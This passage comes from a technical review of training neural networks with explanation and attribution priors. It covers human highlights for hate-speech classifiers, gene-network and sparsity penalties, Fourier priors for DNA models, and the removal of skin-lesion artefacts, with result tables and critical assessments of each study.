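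| Training of BERT | Accuracy | Group AUC | Agreement with highlights (token F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 69.0% | 0.762 | 0.497 |
| Mathew and colleagues | 69.8% | 0.807 | 0.411 |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | 69.6% | 0.714 | 0.651 |

Accuracy hardly differs, and the fairest model agrees least with the highlights. The two teams split the data differently, so small differences may not mean much. But when Eilertsen and colleagues varied the penalty strength from 0 to 100 within their own setup, token F1 rose from 0.122 to 0.678, while group AUC stayed between 0.711 and 0.722. They supervised only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, so the network may have matched the highlights there and still classified comments much as before.

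One example is a friendly post containing a reclaimed racial slur. The supervised head put 99% of its attention on the slur, and the network still classified the post as normal. This seems right, since a reader would also notice the word and then judge it by context. The example also shows that a high attention weight on a word doesn't mean the word made the post look more hateful, because attention has no sign.

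In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) found a clearer benefit from highlights with a language model of 8 billion parameters. Their system detects hate speech and the moral concerns that a text invokes, such as care, fairness or loyalty. It learns to predict which words people would highlight, then uses these predictions to weight the words in the text summary it passes to the classifier. Leaving out the highlights lowered F1 for moral concerns from 0.47 to 0.42 on the annotated tweets and from 0.67 to 0.60 on short moral scenarios from outside the training data. It made no difference on news articles. Removing the words the model selected lowered its confidence by 0.25 when it was trained with highlights and by 0.04 when it was not, so the selected words did affect the predictions. Fu and Rizoiu did not try random highlights or test whether the system treats identity words more fairly.

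### Whose highlights?

Averaging the highlights assumes that annotators are looking for the same thing. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between annotators' highlights as the number of words they share divided by the number that any of them marked. The overlap was only 0.35 for HateXplain, compared with 0.67 for a set of Portuguese comments that two experts annotated.

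One HateXplain post calls people who support immigration and Islamic refugees idiots. Two annotators labelled it hate speech and highlighted words such as "immigration" and "islamic". The third labelled it merely offensive and was the only one to highlight "idiot". A majority vote drops "idiot", although it is probably the best explanation for the third annotator's label. Muscato and colleagues found that a network trained on the majority's labels and highlights classified the post as hate speech. When they trained it instead on the share of annotators who chose each label and highlighted each word, the network also used "idiot" as evidence and assigned a 70% probability to "offensive" and 30% to "hate speech". They present this as capturing the diversity of the rationales, but the probabilities are nearly the reverse of the annotators' two-to-one split in favour of hate speech.

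Their wider results also leave it unclear how much the choice of words matters. They measured the distance between the network's probabilities and the annotators' split over the labels, where zero is a perfect match. In one set of tests, they kept the majority label and adapted Eilertsen and colleagues' method. The distance was 0.180 with the majority's highlights and 0.124 with every word that any annotator marked. Randomly sampled words gave 0.131, so most of the improvement did not depend on including the minority's highlights. Using shares for both labels and highlights gave 0.118, but this also changed the labels. These results come from a single random seed.

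Treating disagreement over labels as labelling error makes a classifier look more accurate. Eilertsen and colleagues identified 335 test posts whose labels they thought might be inconsistent. Excluding these posts raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%. Given the size of the test set, the network must have got nearly nine in ten of these posts wrong, so its accuracy would have risen whether or not the labels were mistaken. The researchers acknowledge that some of the posts may reflect legitimate disagreement.

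Another option is to keep the annotators' judgments separate. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) predict each annotator's label and generate a free-text rationale for that annotator. The classifier receives a learned vector for each annotator and details such as age and nationality, and a second model writes the explanation. They tested this on 488 items where four people judged whether one statement follows from another, not on hate speech. Macro F1 was 93.9%, against 70.5% for an earlier classifier without explanations. They credit the explanations for the gain, but they froze the classifier while training the second model, so learning to explain could not have improved the classifier.

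Separate predictions would preserve disagreement over a reclaimed slur, for example between the people it once targeted and everyone else. A website using these predictions would still have to choose whose judgement to follow when deciding whether to remove a post.

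## Gene expression and patient records: priors on how features relate

A gene expression profile records how active each of thousands of genes is in a patient's cells. Nobody can mark the important genes in a profile the way an annotator marks the offensive word in a comment, because biologists seldom know how much a particular gene should count towards predicting whether a drug will work. But they know a good deal about which genes work together, and Erion and colleagues turned this kind of knowledge into penalties that compare a model's attributions with one another. These penalties don't require anyone to judge individual features as right or wrong, whereas Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty needs a mask of irrelevant features and Liu and Avci's prior needs a target for each listed word.

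### Penalties without targets

The first penalty is for images, where neighbouring pixels should usually have a similar influence on the prediction. If φᵢⱼ is the attribution of the pixel in row i and column j, the penalty for one image is

$$\Omega_{\text{pixel}} = \sum_{i,j} |\phi_{i+1,j} - \phi_{i,j}| + |\phi_{i,j+1} - \phi_{i,j}|$$

In a row of four pixels, attributions of 0, 1, 0 and 1 give a penalty of 3, while 0, 0, 1 and 1 give a penalty of only 1. A network could also lower the penalty by shrinking all its attributions without changing its predictions, so Erion and colleagues first divide each image's attributions by their standard deviation.

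For genes, a biological network determines which features count as neighbours. Let φ̄ᵢ be the average size of gene i's attribution over all patients, ignoring its sign, and let Wᵢⱼ be the strength of the link between genes i and j. Counting each pair once, the penalty is

$$\Omega_{\text{graph}} = \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,(\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j)^2$$

Two genes with a link of strength 1 and attributions of 0.8 and 0.2 incur a penalty of 0.6², or 0.36. The penalty is zero when the attributions are equal, whether both are 0.8, 0.5 or 0, so the data can still determine whether the pair matters. Because φ̄ ignores signs, one gene can also raise the predicted drug response while its neighbour lowers it.

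The third penalty is for tasks where a few features should be enough. It uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. For p features,

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j|}{2p\sum_i \bar\phi_i}, \qquad \Omega_{\text{sparse}} = -2G$$

With four features, G is 0 if all have the same attribution, 0.5 if two split the total equally, and 0.75 if one has all of it. An L1 penalty, the more common choice, adds up the absolute values of the weights or attributions. This penalty is 1 for an attribution of 1 on a single feature but only 0.5 for an attribution of 1/8 on each of the four, so it can favour the less sparse model. The Gini coefficient avoids this because it depends only on each feature's share of the total.

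### One random reference per step

All three penalties need an attribution for every feature at every training step. Integrated gradients would be too slow, at 20 to 300 gradient computations per input. Expected gradients instead averages integrated gradients over many reference inputs x′ from the training data D:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

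The integral disappears because integrating over α from 0 to 1 is the same as averaging over random points on the path. To estimate the expression, a program picks a random training example and a random point on the line between it and x. It computes the gradient at that point and multiplies it by the difference between x and the example. Black pixels can now receive attributions, since some of the references are lighter there.

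In the earlier example, f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2, if half of the training inputs are 0 and half are 2, integrated gradients gives 1 with a reference of 0 and 0 with a reference of 2, so expected gradients gives 1/2. This equals f(2) minus the average output over the references, so completeness still holds. A single random draw is a much rougher estimate, giving 2 a quarter of the time, when the reference is 0 and the point falls on the sloping half of the path, and 0 otherwise.

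Erion and colleagues needed 100 to 200 draws to explain a finished model's prediction, but one draw per example was enough during training for their image networks. The weights change only slightly at each step, so the errors largely average out over thousands of steps, as they do when ordinary training estimates the loss from small batches of data. Each example can use another from its batch as the reference, so the method adds only one gradient computation per step.

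The errors don't cancel completely when the penalty is nonlinear. If the penalty in the example were the square of the attribution, its correct value would be 1/4, but single draws average 1. The penalty then also discourages gradients that vary along the path. This seems to do little harm in practice. On artificial data, Erion and colleagues trained models to stop relying on one of two correlated features. One draw of expected gradients achieved this faster than plain gradients or integrated gradients, and more draws only increased the total computation.

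Expected gradients explained trained models better than integrated gradients in 17 of 18 tests on one artificial dataset, but by small margins. One test removes the features with the most positive attributions and measures how much the output changes. Expected gradients scored 3.61, integrated gradients 3.54 and plain gradients 0.04. An earlier version of the work, *Learning Explainable Models Using Attribution Priors* (2019), also tested gradients multiplied by the feature's value, which scored 3.47. Most of the improvement over plain gradients therefore comes from this multiplication rather than from averaging along a path.

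### A real gene network and a random one

The leukaemia experiment used gene expression from 218 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and tests of 145 drugs on their tumour cells. The network took a patient's expression profile and a drug's name and predicted the concentration needed to kill half of the cells. No patient appeared in both the training and test data. Erion and colleagues first trained an ordinary network, then trained it for five more passes through the data, alternating between the usual loss and the gene penalty. The links came from a gene network for blood-forming stem cells in the HumanBase database.

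They repeated the experiment ten times on different splits of the patients and compared R², the share of the variation in drug response that a model explains. The gene penalty gave the highest R² of all the methods, including a graph convolutional network, which builds the gene network into its architecture. The gains were modest, with scores roughly between 0.34 and 0.40. For each change to the ordinary network, the table gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect.

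| Change to the ordinary network | p-value for the difference in R² |
|---|---|
| Penalty with the real gene network | 0.002 |
| Penalty with a random network | 0.23 |
| Penalty on the size of every attribution | 0.12 |
| Additional training without a penalty | 0.76 |

Using plain gradients in the gene penalty instead of expected gradients gave no significant gain either.

The random network has as many links as the real one, but between random pairs of genes. The comparison is strong evidence because it changes only the biological information and keeps the same penalty, attribution method and training procedure. If smoothing attributions across any set of links improved predictions, the random network should have helped too. In similar tests of human highlights, random sentences gave nearly half of the gain from human ones on film reviews, and random highlights have matched human ones in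 visual question answering.

The random network is an imperfect control because real gene networks have hubs and tight clusters, which random placement of links destroys. The benefit could therefore come from the network's shape instead of from which genes it links. Shuffling the gene names on the real network would separate the two explanations. The difference between the two networks is probably genuine, although a significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other don't prove it. The t statistics were 3.59 for the real network and 1.25 for the random one, which puts the networks at least 2.3 standard errors apart if the scores varied equally in all groups.

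Erion and colleagues also checked which genes the models relied on. With the gene penalty, the most important genes pointed to 155 known biological pathways, compared with two for the ordinary network. This is weaker evidence than the improvement in R², because a penalty that spreads importance across linked genes tends to highlight whole pathways whether or not they affect drug response.

Networks that have biological pathways built into their connections have done less well against random controls. *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025) compared several such networks with versions whose connections were random but equally sparse, and the random versions did as well or better. Some of the benefit credited to biology may therefore come from having fewer connections. The result doesn't contradict the leukaemia experiment, since a fixed architecture imposes the knowledge differently from a soft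 penalty. *Integrating gene regulatory priors into Transformer attention with scTransformer* (2026) also uses a fixed restriction, allowing attention between genes only where a database of gene regulation supports an interaction. If the database lacks a real interaction, the model can't learn it from the data, though it could under a soft penalty.

### Predicting survival from 100 patients

Erion and colleagues tested the sparsity penalty on a US health survey with 35 measurements, such as age, blood tests and vital signs, for each of 13,000 people. The models predicted who would be alive ten years later. Erion and colleagues trained each model on only 100 people, used another 100 to choose the penalty strength, and tested the model on everyone else. They repeated this 200 times with new random samples.

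The sparsity penalty gave more accurate and sparser models than ordinary training or the established penalties on weights. The Gini penalty and expected gradients both contributed, since accuracy was significantly lower when plain gradients replaced expected gradients or an L1 penalty replaced the Gini penalty. Among the less accurate alternatives, an L1 penalty on all the network's weights came closest. The accuracy advantage seems to depend on having little data. In the 2019 version, which also trained models on the full dataset, every method could reach an AUC of 0.85, though the sparsity penalty did so with fewer features.

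Sparsity alone cannot identify a shortcut. In the two-feature model, the weights (4, 0) and (0, 4) have the same Gini coefficient, so the penalty would be the same for a model that used only the shortcut. Linking the two features in a gene-style network would favour (2, 2), which also uses the shortcut. These priors can reduce overfitting when they describe the task well. However, the test patients came from the same survey as the training patients, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would work on patients from outside it.

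Sparsity penalties can also change attributions without acting on them directly. *Structure-Aware Compound-Protein Affinity Prediction via Graph Neural Networks with Group Lasso Regularization* (2025) predicts how strongly potential drugs bind to proteins and uses group lasso, which pushes groups of weights towards zero together. The penalty improved a score for whether attributions point in the right direction by 47% with one attribution method, 15% with another and 8% with integrated gradients. A study that reported only one of these methods could make the benefit look much larger or smaller.

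### The cost of smoothness in photographs

The pixel penalty made image classifiers more resistant to noise but less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it lowered accuracy from 0.93 to 0.85. When Erion and colleagues added heavy random noise to the test images, the network trained with the penalty was more than twice as accurate as the one trained without it. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients did not give this benefit.

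This comparison used the strongest penalty that kept accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. With a limit of 1%, the penalized network's accuracy was 0.925, against 0.930 for the ordinary network, but the penalty helped only slightly on noisy images, as did plain gradients. Expected gradients therefore had a clear advantage only when accuracy on clean images fell by a large amount. Most of the method's advantage over integrated gradients came from choosing random points along the path. Using many references mainly helped the attributions include dark regions.

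Erion and colleagues also fine-tuned a network on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Its attributions became smoother under expected gradients, the method guided during training, and also under integrated gradients and plain gradients. This makes it less likely that the network only learned to produce smooth expected gradients. Accuracy fell from 70.9% to 69.9% after one pass through the data.

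### Short patterns in DNA

Smoothness suits some genomic data better than others. Transcription factors are proteins that control genes by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs, typically 6 to 20 letters long. A network can learn to predict whether a protein binds within a 1,000-letter sequence, and biologists then use the network's attributions to find the motifs. Those attributions are often noisy and change when training starts from different random weights. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate interpretability methods for genomic models, notes that understanding of these models still lags behind their predictive success.

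Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020), in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, penalise attributions that fluctuate faster along the sequence than a motif should. A Fourier transform describes the attributions as a sum of waves. If m̂ᵢ is the share of the total magnitude in wave i, where a higher i means a faster wave, the penalty is

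$$L_p = 1 - \sum_i w_i\,\hat m_i$$

The weight wᵢ is 1 for slow waves and falls gradually once the waves become too fast for a motif of six or seven letters. If slow waves have 80% of the magnitude and a fast wave with weight 0.4 has the other 20%, the penalty is 1 − 0.8 − 0.08 = 0.12. The penalty doesn't depend on where the motifs are, and computing it doesn't require knowing what they look like.

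For networks that predict whether a protein binds or whether the DNA is accessible, the penalty raised test accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points on four datasets, comparing the best of 30 runs with the penalty to the best of 30 without it. Attributions improved more. On simulated DNA with known motifs, the share of importance on the motifs rose from 22% to 66%. In networks that predict the amount of binding at each DNA letter, the share on binding sites that a separate experiment had identified rose from 69% to 79%. Tseng and colleagues penalised plain gradients but measured these results with DeepSHAP, a different attribution method, so the improvement wasn't specific to the method used in training.

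They also tried two of Erion and colleagues' penalties on the same type of data. The pixel-style smoothness penalty adds a term for both edges of every motif, so the network can lower the penalty by finding fewer motifs. The sparsity penalty is lowest when a single letter has all the importance. After tuning, the prediction loss on validation data was 0.268 with smoothness, 0.269 with sparsity and 0.262 with the Fourier penalty. Ordinary weight decay improved prediction more than the Fourier penalty did, but it gave worse attributions than training with no penalty.

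The Fourier penalty also reduced reliance on a shortcut that nobody had marked. DNA that regulates genes often contains more of the letters G and C than other DNA does, so a network can use their overall frequency instead of the motifs. In simulated sequences, Tseng and colleagues made G and C up to four percentage points more common in the background of the positive examples. The ordinary network relied on this difference more than the one with the penalty, plausibly because evidence scattered over single letters makes the attributions fluctuate rapidly, which the penalty discourages. But they measured reliance through attributions, and a test on DNA where the difference was absent or reversed would have been more direct.

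### Learning importance from descriptions

Biologists may also know facts about each gene without knowing how those facts relate to a disease. They might know, for example, how often a gene mutates, whether it regulates other genes, and how many connections it has. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, use a second network to learn the relationship. This prior network g receives the description of each gene and predicts its importance, while the main network f makes the medical prediction. To the average task loss of f, training adds the penalty

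$$\lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i} |\phi_i(x) - g(m_i)|$$

where φᵢ(x) is gene i's attribution in sample x, mᵢ is the gene's description, and g(mᵢ) is its predicted importance. If g predicts 0.6 for a gene and its attribution is 0.2, the penalty for that gene is 0.4λ. Training alternates between the networks, so f can raise the attribution or g can lower its prediction. A gene that looks important by chance will have less influence if genes with similar descriptions turn out not to matter.

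Weinberger and colleagues tested this on two tasks. One was to predict the level of amyloid-β, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, from the activity of 12,326 genes in 1,742 samples. The other was to predict how leukaemia cells from 217 patients would respond to the drug dasatinib. The table gives the mean squared error over five splits of the data, so lower is better.

| Training | Alzheimer's protein | Leukaemia drug |
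|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.78 | 0.938 |
| L1 penalty on weights | 0.74 | 0.838 |
| Descriptions as additional inputs | 1.06 | 1.158 |
| Learned prior, random descriptions | 0.82 | 0.915 |
| Learned prior, real descriptions | 0.67 | 0.786 |

The random descriptions serve as a control, like the random gene network. They gave little or no benefit, so the second network and the additional penalty don't explain the improvement. The comparison with the L1 penalty is less decisive. The learned prior reduced the error by a further 9% on the Alzheimer's task and 6% on the leukaemia task, but its standard errors were 0.13 and 0.065, as large as or larger than these gains. Much of that uncertainty may arise because some splits are harder for every method. Comparing the methods within each split would show whether the advantage was consistent.

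Researchers can also examine the prior network, g. In the leukaemia model, it gave most weight to how connected a gene's expression is to that of other genes, which fits earlier ideas about what drives cancer. But g learns which genes are important partly from the attributions of f. If f relies on a shortcut shared by many genes with similar descriptions, g could learn to rate those genes as important and reinforce the mistake.

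Language models can also turn descriptions into importance scores, using knowledge from outside the training data. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) uses such scores to set the prior probability that a statistical model includes each feature. It builds on an earlier method, LLM-Lasso, which puts the scores into an L1-style penalty and uses cross-validation to set how much weight they get. With little data, cross-validation is noisy and can make the model rely too heavily on poor scores. Deep attribution priors require a similar choice of λ, although random descriptions raised the error on the Alzheimer's task only from 0.78 to 0.82.

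## Skin-lesion photographs and medical scans: removing the influence of a known artefact

People who train a network on medical images can sometimes name the exact object it should ignore, unlike the biologists in the gene experiments. A public collection from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) contains 19,372 photographs of benign skin lesions and 2,282 of malignant ones. About half of the benign photographs show a coloured patch near the lesion, and none of the malignant ones do, so in this collection a patch means that the lesion is benign. The absence of a patch makes malignancy more likely, because malignant lesions appear in 11% of all the photographs but about 19% of those without a patch.

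### One score for a whole patch

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, tried to remove this shortcut by penalising the patch's influence. They measured that influence with contextual decomposition, an attribution method that scores a group of pixels together rather than one at a time. The method splits every value inside the network into β, the part credited to the group, and γ, the part credited to everything else. It carries both parts through the layers, and their final values add up to the network's output.

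A weighted sum is easy to split because each input contributes separately. Many units also replace negative values with zero, and splitting their output requires a rule. A common rule assigns the group whatever the unit would output if it received β alone, and assigns the remainder to γ. If the patch contributes 2 to a unit and the rest of the image contributes −1, the unit outputs 1, which the rule splits into 2 for the patch and −1 for the rest. If the patch contributes −1 and the rest contributes 3, the unit outputs 2 and the patch gets a score of 0, even though the output would have been 3 without the patch. So the method can also miss some of a patch's influence.

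The loss adds a penalty for each group S that has a target score t:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_S \lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S} \rVert_1$$

The target attribution for a patch is zero. A program made the masks by dividing each photograph into segments of similar colour and marking those whose average colour was far from typical Caucasian skin. This rule suits this collection, but it could mark healthy darker skin as an artefact.

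Rieger and colleagues started from a network pretrained on everyday photographs and trained only its final layers. The results are averages over three runs.

| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the patched images | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
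| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The second row is the most useful comparison. Leaving the patched photographs out of training gave about half of the improvement, without a penalty term or a new attribution method. Discarding them does little harm here because benign photographs are plentiful, but this would not be an option if every benign photograph had a patch. The poor result for the gradient penalty is less informative because the method needed so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to use small batches and a low learning rate, and could not tune it as widely.

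They also found that the ordinary network and the corrected one both used another shortcut, treating rulers as evidence of cancer. By a rough count, 13% of the malignant photographs and 5% of the benign ones include a ruler or similar measure, because doctors often want to record the size of a lesion they think is cancerous. Correcting for one artefact does not stop a network from using others that nobody has masked.

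Scoring groups of pixels helps with some shortcuts that a mask cannot separate from the object. In one test, each handwritten digit had its own colour in training, and the colours were inverted at test time. A single pixel shows colour but not shape, so Rieger and colleagues penalised the scores of single pixels but not those of larger groups. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%. With penalties on gradients or expected gradients, it was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. On Decoy MNIST, where the patch is separate from the digit, accuracy was at least 97% with each of the three penalties.

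The penalty can also use a nonzero target. In a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, Rieger and colleagues used it to increase the importance of race and its interactions with other features. Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, the share wrongly classed as high-risk fell from 47% without the penalty to 39% with it. Hiding race from the model instead gave 44%. For white defendants, the share fell from 22% to 20% with the penalty.

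Rieger and colleagues also said that their method, which uses contextual decomposition, was faster and needed less memory than penalties on gradients because it doesn't differentiate a gradient. They said expected gradients was too slow and memory-intensive to test on the skin photographs. Erion and colleagues disputed this. When they trained all the layers of the same network on the same photographs, expected gradients was faster and used less memory than contextual decomposition. They attributed the reported advantage to freezing the early layers and computing those layers' part of the decomposition in advance. Rieger and colleagues' own timings on digits, without frozen layers, support this explanation. One pass through the data took 17.1 seconds with their method, 17.8 with expected gradients and 11.2 with the gradient penalty, and their method used the most memory.

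The disagreement is mostly about which task to time. Contextual decomposition is efficient when each image has only a few groups to score and most of the network is frozen, as in the skin experiment. Using it with a prior that compares every pixel with its neighbours would require a separate forward pass for each pixel. Erion and colleagues also note that each type of layer needs its own splitting rule, so the method doesn't work automatically with every network.

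### Flat at the training images, steep between them

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, argue that a network can satisfy a gradient penalty at every training image and still depend on the artefact.

Suppose x₂ is 1 when a photograph has a patch and 0 when it doesn't, and the network's score for cancer includes the term

$$-4\,(3x_2^2 - 2x_2^3)$$

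The slope of this term is −24x₂(1 − x₂), which is zero at both 0 and 1. Every training photograph therefore has a zero gradient for the patch, and the penalty is zero too. But the term itself is 0 without a patch and −4 with one, so the patch still has a large effect on the prediction.

Because the curve is flat at both ends, it has to be steep in between. Its slope reaches −6 halfway, compared with −4 for a straight line between the same two values. Strong weight decay, or anything else that forces the function to be smooth, discourages such curves, but it can also stop the network from responding sharply to the lesion.

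Heo and colleagues prove a version of this for Gaussian processes, which are flexible statistical models with an explicit length scale (the distance over which the function can change substantially). Even if the gradient for an irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, changing that feature can still change the prediction. Their lower bound on this change is small only when the length scale is large, meaning the function is very smooth. They saw the same problem in a small neural network with two input features. Without weight decay, the class boundary ran in the right direction at each training point but curved in between, and strong weight decay straightened it.

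Their alternative is to change the irrelevant features during training and require the right answer anyway. If the mask m is 1 for irrelevant features, the loss for one example is

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_i| \le \kappa} \ell(f(x + \epsilon \odot m), y)$$

The second term is the highest loss that a change of size up to κ can produce, with the mask restricting the change to irrelevant features. In the two-feature model with input (1, 1) and κ = 2, the shortcut x₂ can fall to −1. The weights (2, 2) then give a score of 0 and a loss of 0.69, while (4, 0) still gives a score of 4 and a loss of 0.02. Training therefore favours the intended feature. The same term would also detect the flat-ended curve, because moving x₂ from 1 to 0 changes the score by 4.

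A second theorem gives an upper bound on how much the prediction can change after this kind of training. The bound is proportional to the largest distance between any possible input and the nearest input that training covered. If training achieves a low loss over the whole range of the irrelevant feature, that distance is zero and the function doesn't have to be smooth.

Finding the most harmful change exactly is impractical in a deep network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. The first averages the loss over random noise. The second, adversarial perturbation, takes seven gradient steps to search for a harmful change. The third computes an interval guaranteed to contain the network's output for every allowed change, then trains on the worst end of that interval. These intervals become too wide to be useful in large networks.

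### When the artefact has many pixels

Perturbation works less well when many features repeat the same misleading information. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear regression in which D irrelevant features all equal y in training, and one relevant feature equals y plus noise with variance 1/K. If training adds random noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant feature, the weights are

$$w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{D + K}, \qquad w_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{1}{D + K}$$

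With K = 10 and one irrelevant feature, the relevant feature gets a weight of 0.91. With ninety irrelevant features, its weight is only 0.10, while each irrelevant feature has a weight of 0.01, for a total of 0.90. The added noise largely cancels when the model averages the ninety features, so their average predicts y more precisely than the relevant feature does. Thousands of pixels in a photograph's background, or in a patch, can likewise carry the same information.

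This result depends on the size of the noise. With noise of variance 100, the relevant feature's weight would return to 0.92 even with ninety irrelevant features. The calculation shows that a fixed amount of noise is too weak for a large artefact. It doesn't explain why combining perturbation with a gradient penalty should help, because random noise in a linear regression has the same average effect as a gradient penalty on the irrelevant features, which penalises their squared weights.

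The experiments give a better reason to combine them. Heo and colleagues used a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy fills half of the image and can be on either side of the digit. They also used the sugar beet leaves, with the background replaced by an average value at test time, and the ISIC photographs. Each cell gives the average accuracy over classes, followed by the accuracy for the worst group. The groups are the classes, except that benign skin photographs with and without patches count as separate groups. Figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

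| Training | Harder decoy digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 / 10.5 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 77.3 / 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 / 46.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 14.5 / 10.0 | 67.9 / 54.2 | 73.4 / 60.9 |
| Random noise | 29.5 / 19.5 | 76.3 / 64.5 | 77.1 / 55.2 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 67.6 / 51.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 78.7 / 64.4 |
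| Interval bounds | 68.1 / 47.6 | 76.6 / 73.8 | 75.1 / 64.2 |
| Adversarial and gradient penalty | 96.9 / 95.8 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 79.6 / 67.5 |
| Intervals and gradient penalty | 96.9 / 95.0 | 81.7 / 80.1 | 78.4 / 65.2 |

On the digits, the gradient penalty alone reached 72.5% and adversarial perturbation alone reached 67.6%, but together they reached 96.9%. The networks' gradients may explain this improvement. The gradient penalty made the decoy's gradients extremely small but also shrank the digit's, so the decoy's were still about a quarter as large. With interval bounds, this ratio was only 0.05, but the decoy's gradients were much larger in absolute terms. Combining the methods kept both the ratio and the absolute size of the decoy's gradients small.

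The skin-photograph test is the most favourable of the three. For the digits, Heo and colleagues chose the settings on validation images in which the decoy no longer matched the digit. On the leaves, the combined method that used adversarial perturbation did slightly worse than adversarial perturbation alone. On the skin photographs, the combined methods took 3.5 to 7 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.3 times for the gradient penalty.

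Contextual decomposition did much worse in Heo and colleagues' experiments than in the original paper. It failed on the digits and the leaves, and on the skin photographs it performed about as well as the gradient penalty, which it had easily beaten before. The new experiments used a small network without pretraining and different performance measures, so they are not an exact replication, but they suggest that the earlier ranking of the two penalties depended on the set-up.

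Another test used about 600 everyday photographs in six classes, with human-approved masks for misleading regions. Adding noise to those regions lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from 96.4% to 87.5%. The network trained with adversarial perturbation and the gradient penalty fell only from 94.6% to 93.8%. With the gradient penalty alone, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.2%. This was a smaller drop than with ordinary training, but accuracy was lower both with and without the noise.

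### What the correction means in a clinic

A single accuracy figure for the skin photographs does not show the trade-off between two kinds of error. The last column of this table is the mean of the previous two columns. It covers only photographs without patches, because no malignant photograph has a patch.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
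| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 72.1% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial perturbation | 65.4% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| Adversarial and gradient penalty | 69.6% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

The gradient penalty raised accuracy on patch-free benign lesions by 11 points but lowered it on cancers by 16 points. Suppose 10,000 people attend a clinic where nobody wears a patch, and 1,000 of them have cancer. The corrected network would raise about 2,960 false alarms, compared with 3,970 for the ordinary network, but it would miss about 368 cancers instead of 204. If every alarm leads to a biopsy, about six people would avoid an unnecessary biopsy for each additional cancer missed. Few doctors would accept that trade-off, since a biopsy is a minor procedure and an untreated melanoma can be fatal.

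The ordinary network probably caught more cancers partly because of the shortcut. It had learned to treat the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer, so it calls more patch-free lesions malignant, including benign ones. Removing the shortcut removes this bias, but a clinic might get a similar result from the ordinary network by requiring a higher score before it calls a lesion malignant. The means in the table support this reading, because neither penalty alone separates benign from malignant lesions better than ordinary training does. The combined method is better by about two points, which is small for an average of three runs. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on cancers had a standard deviation of 11 points between runs.

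The most dangerous error would be to classify a malignant lesion as benign because it has a patch beside it. The collection has no photographs of malignant lesions with patches, so none of these figures measures how often this would happen. Pasting patches onto photographs of cancers would test this directly. Heo and colleagues came closest by replacing the patches in benign photographs with the average colour. This reduced accuracy on those photographs from 99.0% to 62.2% for networks trained with adversarial perturbation, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for networks trained with interval bounds. The results varied widely between runs, and the replacement itself may have caused errors. Even so, falls this large suggest that the networks still relied on the patches.

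### Better maps without better diagnoses

Doctors and researchers often check for shortcuts by looking at an attribution map. If the map highlights the lungs instead of the shoulder, they take this as a sign that the network will work elsewhere. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this assumption by training networks with masks and measuring both the maps and the accuracy.

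They built two chest X-ray tasks with a planted shortcut. In the heart task, the network had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two sources. In the training data, 90% of the healthy patients came from one source, and most of the sick patients came from the other. The test data reversed this. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the sources differ visibly. In the pneumonia task, the shortcut was whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The masks were boxes that experts drew around signs of the disease.

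They tested GradMask as well as Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty. GradMask takes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores and penalises it outside the mask. ActDiff makes a copy of each image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and penalises differences between the network's internal representations of the original and the copy. An adversarial version trains a second network to tell these representations apart, and rewards the classifier for making that network fail. The control was a network trained only on the shuffled copies.

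The table gives the AUC on the reversed test data. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and the most important pixels, divided by the total area they cover together. The attributions are integrated gradients, and all results are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
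| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
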